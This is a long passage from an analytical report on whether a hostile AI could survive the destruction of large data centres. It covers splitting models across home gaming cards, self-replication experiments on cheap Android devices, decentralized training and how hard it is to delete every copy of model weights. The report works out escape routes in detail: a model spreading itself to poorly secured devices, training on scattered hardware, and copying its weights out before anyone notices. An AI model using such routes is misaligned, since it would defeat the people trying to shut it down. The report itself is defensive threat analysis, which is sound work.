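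Quantization helps a hostile AI most on small clusters that survive an attack. A trillion-parameter model needs seven H100s at 4 bits per weight instead of thirteen at 8 bits, so the same chips can hold nearly twice as many copies. Quantization can't fit such a model on one gaming card, because 24 GB of memory would leave less than 0.2 bits per weight.

### Splitting one model between homes

Several machines can share a model that is too large for any one of them to hold. Usually, each machine holds a run of consecutive layers. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces a token. The process then repeats for the next token.

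The machines exchange very little data, perhaps 14 KB per token at each step, which any home connection can carry, but the delay between homes slows them down. Suppose twenty homes, each with a 32 GB gaming card, share a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel from one home to the next. Each token then spends 0.6 seconds in transit, which limits the system to fewer than two tokens per second. The cards need only about 9 milliseconds to read the weights, so they sit idle almost all the time. More bandwidth wouldn't help much, because most of the delay comes from distance and network equipment.

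Splitting each layer across all the machines, as is often done with accelerators in a data centre, would be slower. With 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, each token would take at least 3.6 seconds.

While the machines wait, a small model on one machine can guess the next few tokens. The large model can then check them all in one pass, which might double or triple the speed when the guesses are good. The machines can also fill the waiting time by handling many tasks at once, each at a different point in the chain, which raises total output but doesn't finish any individual task sooner.

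Measured speeds are in the range these calculations suggest. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards over the internet at about one token per second. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, used much weaker hardware. They split Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across 15 Android television boxes, each with 4 GB of memory and a price of about $55.

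The boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Gemma 4 uses only about 4 billion of its parameters per token. If the boxes stored it at 4 bits per parameter and could read memory as fast as Saxton's home computer, memory speed would limit them to about 5 tokens per second. Weak processors, software and communication between the boxes probably account for the rest of the slowdown. The boxes were so slow that internet delays would matter little. Moving them to fifteen different homes would add only about half a second to the 2.6 seconds that each token took.

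The fifteen boxes cost about $825 together. One RTX 5090, the gaming card that followed the 4090, costs about three times as much and can hold the same model on its own. Even at a tenth of its theoretical limit, it would run the model more than 200 times as fast as the boxes.

### How soon a gaming card catches up

According to Epoch AI, anyone with one top gaming card can run models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate dates from March 2026 or earlier and is based on the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch compared models on two sets of exam questions, a combined index of several tests and a ranking by users' votes. The four lags were 6, 7, 7 and 12 months. If they still hold, a gaming card in December 2026 can run models as good as the best from between December 2025 and June 2026.

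Part of the lag comes from the gap between the best open models, whatever their size, and closed ones. That gap has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Fitting a model onto one card seems to add a few more months.

Phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz points to a small version of Gemma 4 that runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier. The comparison relies on HumanEval, a test in which models write short, self-contained functions, so it gives little evidence about whether a phone could run an agent through a day's work.

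The same doubt applies to the gaming cards. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Epoch's four measures also mostly reward short answers, so they barely test the abilities an agent needs to plan, use tools and recover from errors over many hours.

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. In replication tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, a newer 27-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than an older one more than four times its size. But Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still make mistakes when combining steps they can do individually.

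Forecasts of when small models will match GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also differ. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on a single RTX 5090 to match it in roughly 18 months, so in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Both forecasts could be right, because Zhou and Freeman's covers only one kind of task, setting up copies on new devices, while Osman's covers capability in general. Small models are clearly getting better at long tasks, but these results don't establish that they are catching up with frontier models, which are also improving.

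Denial can weaken even if the lag never shrinks. Suppose AI becomes able to threaten a country when only large clusters can run it. With a 12-month lag, a gaming card could run an equally capable model a year later. Frontier models would have improved by then and might give defenders better tools, but destroying large clusters would no longer remove the original danger. If the lag is longer for long tasks, defenders would have more time.

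### Anthropic's replication tests

Zhou and Freeman tested the television boxes to see whether cheap devices could run a small model. They also tested autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new hardware and keeps itself running there without human help.

In one set of tests, an AI agent had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, got another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, running on 8 of the 9 hardware types, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026).

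Small models became more reliable when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Red Code reports that advice from a much stronger model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference. Conventional malware can do only what its programmers prepared it to do, but a population of agents could learn from the first few devices of an unfamiliar kind and handle the rest better.

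The other main test covered the whole cycle, in which the agent had to find other machines, copy its program to them and set up a working model on each. Zhou and Freeman built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started the program on one of them. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. None of the other open models they tested completed the cycle.

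*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) describes important limits to these results. The imitation devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the success rate as an upper bound for real devices. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small for it. It installed a different model, which could answer questions on its new machine but might have been unable to continue the spread. An AI that depends on a server to direct its copies still has a central point that humans can attack. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as acknowledging, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

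Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, went further and called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the machines had no password protection. The first two objections are good reasons to doubt that today's models would start spreading by themselves, but they matter less here because a hostile AI facing a strike would already have a motive to spread. The missing passwords matter a great deal, since real devices vary in how well their owners protect them.

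Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. Red Code gives the time needed to prepare devices as 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the larger Gemma model. Although these are preparation times, they roughly match a doubling time of days. Slow inference alone could explain delays this long. An agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to set up its next device would need about 71 hours at the television boxes' speed.

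Ten doublings would turn one infected device into about a thousand. This would take 12 to 21 days at the faster rates and 30 to 63 days at the slower ones, if vulnerable devices remained easy to find and nobody intervened. Defenders would therefore have time to respond, but they would have to find many small targets, with no central server to seize. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

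Zhou and Freeman's forecast for the end of 2026 is rough. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in their test would still need more memory than one television box has. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 15 GB, so it would have to run across several boxes or move to better hardware, such as gaming PCs. It would also have to get into devices with working logins.

### What a swarm of small models can replace

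Even a million television boxes would add very little computing power. In groups of 15 like Zhou and Freeman's, they would generate about 26,000 tokens per second in total. A single H100 running the same model could produce about as much at a tenth of its rated speed, given enough separate tasks. If every group worked on fifteen tasks at once and no box ever waited for another, the million boxes would match about sixteen H100s. One server rack that escaped a strike would give an AI more computing power than all the television boxes in a large city.

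Gaming cards are a much bigger concern. Three RTX 4090s are equivalent to one H100 for running 27-billion-parameter models, so every million of these cards that an AI obtained would add about 330,000 H100-equivalents. The same cards would contribute far less to running a trillion-parameter model, because the AI would have to split each copy between homes. Estimates of the share of devices that is technically usable should therefore give separate figures for small and large models.

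Many small models can best do the work of one large model when the task splits into independent pieces and success is easy to check. If a small model solves a problem only 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success, and a reliable check can pick it out. Looking for errors in computer code sometimes works like this. So does writing to millions of people, since each message needs only modest skill and the recipients' replies show which messages worked.

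More attempts don't help with a problem that the small model can't solve at all. Attempts by copies that share weights also help less than independent attempts would, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If most of them misunderstand a plan in the same way, a majority vote will reproduce the error. Work that depends on one long chain of good judgements, such as directing a military campaign or designing a new training method, is therefore difficult to hand over to a swarm of small models.

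A hostile AI could try using a large model on a few surviving accelerators to make plans and small models on gaming PCs to carry them out. The large model would need to send only short instructions, so internet delay would matter little. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, advice from a stronger model brought no benefit, but the job was narrow and technical, and the stronger model only advised. An AI that could divide a large project into small, checkable jobs might benefit much more. Humans could still disrupt it by finding and shutting down the few clusters able to run the large model, since the small models would then have to do the planning.

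## Judging whether training could continue without large data centres

Frontier training normally takes thousands of accelerators joined by fast links, so losing the large data centres should stop an AI from training better weights. If many small sites can do that work together, a strike on the large ones would only slow training down.

### Why ordinary training needs chips close together

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions of that text, average their results and all make the same adjustment. They exchange these updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so one slow connection delays the whole cluster.

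According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Ordinary participants' internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. Breakdowns also disrupt training. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. A data centre can restart from a saved copy each time, but a network of home computers that disconnect every few minutes would spend most of its time restarting.

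Training also takes far more memory than inference. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the requirement at 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store a high-precision copy of the weights, the latest adjustments to them and running averages of past adjustments. Training a model with 535 billion parameters therefore fills the memory of at least 44 Nvidia B200 accelerators, while two B200s could hold the finished model at 4 bits per weight.

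### How separate sites can train one model

Decentralized training means training one model on many separate sites joined by ordinary internet links. Most of it builds on DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100.
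3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends only this net change.
4. An outer update averages the net changes and applies the result to the shared weights. It also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the model.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two sites finish their 100 steps with values of 0.46 and 0.42. The average change is −0.06, so a plain average would set the weight to 0.44. If earlier rounds also lowered the weight, the outer update would set it slightly below 0.44.

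The result differs from ordinary training because each site works with weights that the others haven't corrected. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can train alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralized one.

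Newer versions remove most of the waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), each site sends a small part of its weights at a time and keeps training during the transfer. A central synchronizer merges whatever has arrived and skips sites that are slow or offline. When a site returns, it picks up the current weights and resumes training.

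### What rarer exchanges and compression save

For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes per weight, a full exchange means sending 200 GB. That takes about 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and nearly four and a half hours at 100 Mbit/s. The table shows the total upload time for a run of 100,000 steps.

| What each site sends | Size | Total at 1 Gbit/s | Total at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, after every step | 200 GB | 5 years | 51 years |
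| Everything, every 100 steps | 200 GB | 19 days | 185 days |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits per weight | 50 GB | 5 days | 46 days |
| Every 100 steps, largest changes only | 2.7 GB | 6 hours | 2.5 days |

The last row uses the compression method from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). For every 4,096 weights, each participant sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the value of each change and 12 bits for its position. The participant keeps the rest and adds them to the next round, so small changes are eventually sent too. *Covenant-72B* reports a reduction in data of more than 146-fold compared with sending 4 bytes per weight, which is about 73-fold compared with the 2 bytes used here.

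Downloads can take longer than uploads, because each participant in this scheme fetches everyone else's changes. Still, the combination of less frequent exchanges and compression makes an otherwise impossible transfer manageable. Memory is a harder problem, because in basic DiLoCo each site must hold the entire model, and 100 billion parameters at 16 bytes each fill twenty H100s. Small clusters can take part, but single gaming cards can't unless the participants also split the model between them.

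### The largest runs so far

Developers have now trained several sizeable models using computers connected over the internet. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Operations | Participants | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 33% on MMLU; Llama 2 7B scored 42% |
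| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 67% on MMLU; Llama 2 70B scored 66% |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Close to a centralized reference run |

Covenant-72B was the largest model trained over the internet when its developers described it in March 2026, and it is the best evidence that this kind of training can produce a competent model. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B on some tests, though it was trained on only about half as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and frontier developers have since moved far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models of 2025 used roughly a thousand times as much compute as any internet training run had.

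Lidin and colleagues report that the exchanges took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give. Uploading one participant's compressed changes, about 2 GB, would take over two minutes at 110 Mbit/s, and downloading nineteen other sets at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes more. Perhaps the participants had faster connections. If they didn't, the accelerators would still have been busy about 60% of the time, so the method doesn't depend on the 70-second figure being right.

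Pluralis-8B was trained on much weaker hardware. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven consecutive stages, so that each machine held only one, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, which was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. But the total amount of computation was small, since by those figures around 25 H100s in a data centre could have done the same work in the same time.

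Larger models should suit this approach better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation in each stage, so the machines spend a larger share of their time calculating. Nobody has yet shown this at frontier scale. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), which tested a system for mixed hardware on models of up to a billion parameters, treats training a 70-billion-parameter model as an open problem. Covenant-72B exceeded that size by requiring every participant to have a powerful server.

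Training across a few data centres is much more advanced. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In related tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. NVIDIA used conventional methods and faster links to train a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

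The most important result for a strike planner may be how well these systems survive losing hardware. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Conventional training spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for training split between eight independent groups. They simulated scattered faults rather than bombing, but the software treats a destroyed site much like a broken one. If seven of eight sites were destroyed, the last could continue training at about an eighth of the original speed.

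### How much compute a dispersed network could gather

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralized training soon and sees the supply of compute as the main obstacle. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while the compute used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to judge how long that growth could last. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, enough to complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

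From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but won't catch up with the frontier this decade. To stay on the earlier trend, someone would have to train a model using about ten times as much compute as Covenant-72B by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI asks whether volunteers can compete with the largest companies, but once a strike had destroyed the large data centres, a hostile AI would only need to improve on its own weights. It might also take over hardware instead of recruiting volunteers. That could give it more computing power than any volunteer network has had, or much less if owners secured their machines.

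A hostile AI might not need to train over the internet at all. In August 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The plan is to train on 18 trillion tokens in about three months (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The run uses eleven Nvidia systems with 72 accelerators each (Huxiu, 2026, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*). The planned total is 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The 792 accelerators would fit in one room and are equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, or one part in 20,000 of the world's stock. A hostile AI that gained control of one surviving cluster this size could do a larger training run there than anyone had done over the internet by early 2026.

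### Whether decentralized training removes the off switch

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training across many sites "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it, and "decentralised" when a community runs it without a central coordinator. The distinction matters for shutting a model down because a government can order a company to stop. Kryś and colleagues argue that if the participants coordinated directly with one another, there might be no obvious place to intervene. They acknowledged in July 2025 that no system was yet fully decentralised.

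The later runs still depended on central parts. In Covenant-72B, a validator chose which contributions to accept, and participants exchanged them through storage run by Cloudflare. Pluralis-8B had a single admission service and relied on machines run by Pluralis to merge the weights. Decoupled DiLoCo relied on a synchronizer. Authorities could have halted any of these runs, at least for a time, by shutting down a few services. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* loosens the requirement that all sites agree exactly after each round, but its tests only went up to about a billion parameters.

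This evidence is less reassuring about a hostile AI. Covenant and Pluralis need gatekeepers largely because strangers might cheat or send bad data, and an AI that controlled every machine would not have that problem. Avraham and colleagues note that someone training a model alone could do without the admission service. The synchronizer in Decoupled DiLoCo runs on ordinary processors, so it would be much easier to replace than a cluster of accelerators. The AI's training run would be "distributed" in Kryś and colleagues' sense, with a single coordinator, but that coordinator would be software with no fixed address and no legal duty to obey orders. Seizing the central parts would delay the AI, perhaps only briefly if it had working copies of the weights elsewhere.

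The startups have made less progress than they hoped. Kryś and colleagues reported that some aimed to match OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model, by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B was still being compared with Llama 2 in March 2026, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a centralized cluster. Kryś and colleagues were right that total compute would still matter, because an AI that uses decentralized training to combine scattered accelerators must still get access to them.

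### How better algorithms lower the requirement

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range wide enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train in 100 days. The table shows how many a group would need to train an equally capable model later in the same amount of time.

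| Years later | 3× less per year | 10× less per year | 60× less per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | Fewer than 1 |

A cluster the size of Marin's could train this model after about three and a half years of algorithmic progress at the slowest rate, or after less than a year at the fastest. Algorithmic progress would also make up for the inefficiency of dispersed training. At the slowest rate, about 20 months of progress would offset even the sixfold penalty projected for 10,000 sites.

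The fastest rates probably overstate what a dispersed group could achieve. Some savings depend on particular hardware. Marin's redesigned training recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as its old one in theory, but only 3.6 times as efficient on the chips the team used. Progress also comes from an industry that runs enormous numbers of experiments, and a strike would destroy much of the hardware it runs them on. A model that takes less compute to train doesn't necessarily take less memory, so the last entry in the table does not show that one accelerator could train a frontier model.

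Even the slowest rate of algorithmic progress steadily weakens denial. In the earlier example of ten million accelerators, a strike had to destroy over 99% of them to stop a training run that needs 100,000. After three years at that rate, the run needs only 3,700, so the strike must destroy over 99.96%, even if the stock hasn't grown. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Even a government that finds and seizes hidden chips can't make researchers or a hostile AI forget a better method.

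### What a strike on large sites would stop

Destroying the 99 large sites on Epoch AI's list would stop the biggest training runs until the hardware was replaced, but it might not stop runs at the scale that produced today's models. About 26 million H100-equivalents would survive, many of them in data centres of around 50 MW. Two such data centres could together hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and NVIDIA's test suggests that they could train a model jointly with little loss of efficiency if the links between them survived. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a much larger run, using 10 GW across a dozen sites. To stop training even at the scale of today's models, humans would also have to keep the AI out of medium-sized data centres.

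The AI would be much worse off if its 100,000 H100-equivalents were all in scattered groups of ten. Each group would have enough memory to train a model of up to 50 billion parameters, and larger models would have to be split between groups. With the sixfold penalty, the whole network would do the work of about 17,000 H100-equivalents in one place. That is still enough for a serious training run, but the run would involve 500 times as many sites as Covenant-72B, and the training methods might fail with that many. A strike that left only groups this small would probably stop frontier training for now and would certainly slow it.

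Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with relatively little further training, would be very hard to stop. Turning Covenant-72B into a chat model took 14.8 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the number used in its original training. A single server with eight B200 GPUs could do that in about ten days. Fine-tuning all the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes far more memory, about as much as 200 H100s have, but developers often train only a small set of added weights, which takes much less.

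Reinforcement learning also suits scattered hardware. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which small clusters can do separately. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines. Generating attempts took about four times as much compute as updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues point to tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although the cause may have been the training recipe rather than the dispersal. The run therefore shows that this kind of training can be coordinated across scattered machines, but not that an AI could improve itself this way.

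Research is the hardest kind of improvement to stop because surviving copies can do it by inference alone. They would still need to test their ideas, but they could learn a lot about large experiments from small ones. Hall reports that Marin's earlier experiments predicted the performance of models trained with 300 times as much compute to within 0.2%. For the 535-billion-parameter model, the team's trial runs took about 1% of the planned compute, roughly the amount Pluralis gathered from 330 machines. After a strike, an AI could run fewer experiments and couldn't quickly use its best ideas at full scale, but it could have a much more efficient method ready by the time it regained a large cluster.

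## Tracing how many copies of the weights exist

A hostile AI can use surviving hardware only if there are weights to load onto it. In principle, humans could therefore stop the AI by destroying every copy of its weights, without destroying the chips. Whether they could do that depends mostly on who has the copies.

| Who has the weights | Example | What destroying the known copies would achieve |
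|---|---|---|
| Anyone who downloaded them | GLM-5.2 | Almost nothing, because unknown holders can share them again |
| The developer and its cloud partners | Anthropic's Fable 5 | An end to ordinary use, though stray copies might remain |
| The developer alone | A model still in testing | Perhaps an end to the model, but nobody could prove it |
| The developer and a thief | No publicly confirmed case for a frontier model | The loss of the developer's copies but not the thief's |

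The number of copies matters because one surviving copy can replace all the rest. Suppose authorities have a 99% chance of finding and destroying any given copy. If there are ten copies, they have a 90% chance of destroying them all. With 100 copies the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. The true odds are probably worse, because people who want to keep a copy will hide it.

### The suspension of June 2026

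On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. LBC reported that Anthropic had also asked Amazon's cloud division to cut off all users in all regions.

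One company could therefore withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people almost at once. But the order ended access without destroying any weights, so Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Withdrawing access works on customers because they depend on the company's servers, but it would do little against a hostile AI that already controlled those servers.

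The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. On 16 June it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse and share them (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai took advantage of the timing, saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

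Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 even if the Chinese government had ordered it to, because other organisations had copies. NVIDIA (2026) began offering the model on its own service on 2 July. That month, the model-sharing website Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems. The leading closed models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware instead (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

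GLM-5.2 didn't fully replace what Anthropic had withdrawn. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

### How far open models trail

The lag between open and closed models shows roughly how capable the remaining models would be if humans destroyed every copy of the best closed ones. Estimates for 2026 range from three to ten months, mostly because they use different tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both measure hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and separates those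 with public questions from those with private ones.

| Test | Date of estimate | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
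| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Broad set of benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |

The gap between public and private benchmarks suggests that the short lags are too optimistic because developers tune models for benchmarks, which was already a concern with small open models. The long lags may be too pessimistic, because researchers often test open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform worse, and because OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one of the "private" benchmarks.

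Tests of long tasks matter most when assessing a hostile AI. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, but on short hacking tasks it trailed by only four months. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Still, for the abilities a hostile AI would need, a lag of six to ten months is probably a better guess than three.

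Studies disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, and finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

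The lag also moves up and down between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Less than five months after the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, anyone in the world could download a model that did better on these tests.

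All these comparisons use publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A hostile AI that emerged inside a laboratory could therefore be further ahead of every published substitute than the table shows.

### How far published weights spread

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and its weights take up 1.51 TB at 16 bits each. Anyone with a 1 Gbit/s connection could download them in about three and a half hours. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At 8 bits each, they would fit on one ordinary hard drive, taking up 2.8 TB.

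Nobody knows how many complete copies of these files exist. Hugging Face publishes download counts, but these measure requests for files rather than existing copies. The count rises each time a company's servers fetch the same model again, and it misses copies made from a colleague's drive. Mirror sites, which host further copies, keep their own records or none.

Indirect evidence suggests that many copies exist. Gordon reported in June 2026 that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, all came from Chinese companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as good enough for many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic its money. Companies that rely on these models have a commercial reason to keep their own copies, probably with backups.

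A more exact count would hardly change the conclusion for a model this popular, because destroying every copy is practically impossible whether there are 1,000 or 100,000. A count would be more useful for an obscure model that a few dozen people have downloaded, or in the first hours after a release.

### Copies of a closed model

Even a model that its developer never releases has many copies. Some are checkpoints, which the developer saves regularly during training so that a breakdown doesn't ruin the run. If a developer saves one checkpoint a day for three months and keeps them all, it ends up with about 90, and the last few may be almost as capable as the finished model.

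Running the model creates more copies, because every group of accelerators that runs it must hold the weights in memory. If a developer devoted 500,000 H100-equivalents to a model that needs 63 for each copy, about 8,000 copies would be in memory at once. These are the easiest to destroy, because cutting the power erases an accelerator's memory. Copies on drives survive a power cut, and each site probably keeps at least one so that it can restart quickly.

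Cloud partners add more sites. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* reports that Anthropic offers Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The developer may also have backups, versions with fewer bits per weight, and versions adapted for particular jobs. An honest developer with good records could probably list most of these places, and destroying the copies there would end all normal use of the model.

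Proving that no copy of the weights remains is much harder. Plutonium is a physical material, so inspectors can estimate how much a country's reactors produced and look for a shortfall. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so there is no shortfall to find. A developer can let inspectors watch it wipe a drive, but it can't show them that no other drive holds a copy.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof records of the whole training run would not prove that every copy had been deleted, because someone might still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett is mainly worried about governments that don't trust each other. With a hostile AI, even an honest developer might not know whether the AI had copied itself elsewhere before anyone noticed. A plan to stop the AI should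 therefore assume that at least one copy survives, unless the AI never had a connection through which the weights could have left.

### Security levels, leaks and thefts

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers it should be able to stop.

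| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack whatever looks easy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations by those states |

RAND judged in 2024 that reaching level 5 would take years of further work. Developers generally describe their security by their own standards rather than RAND's levels. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened its protections against criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It did not claim it could stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, so its security was probably around level 3, at best.

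RAND's scale ranks human attackers, but a hostile AI working inside a developer's network might already have access to the weights or to the software that moves them between sites. A company that is well protected against thieves could therefore still be poorly protected against its own model.

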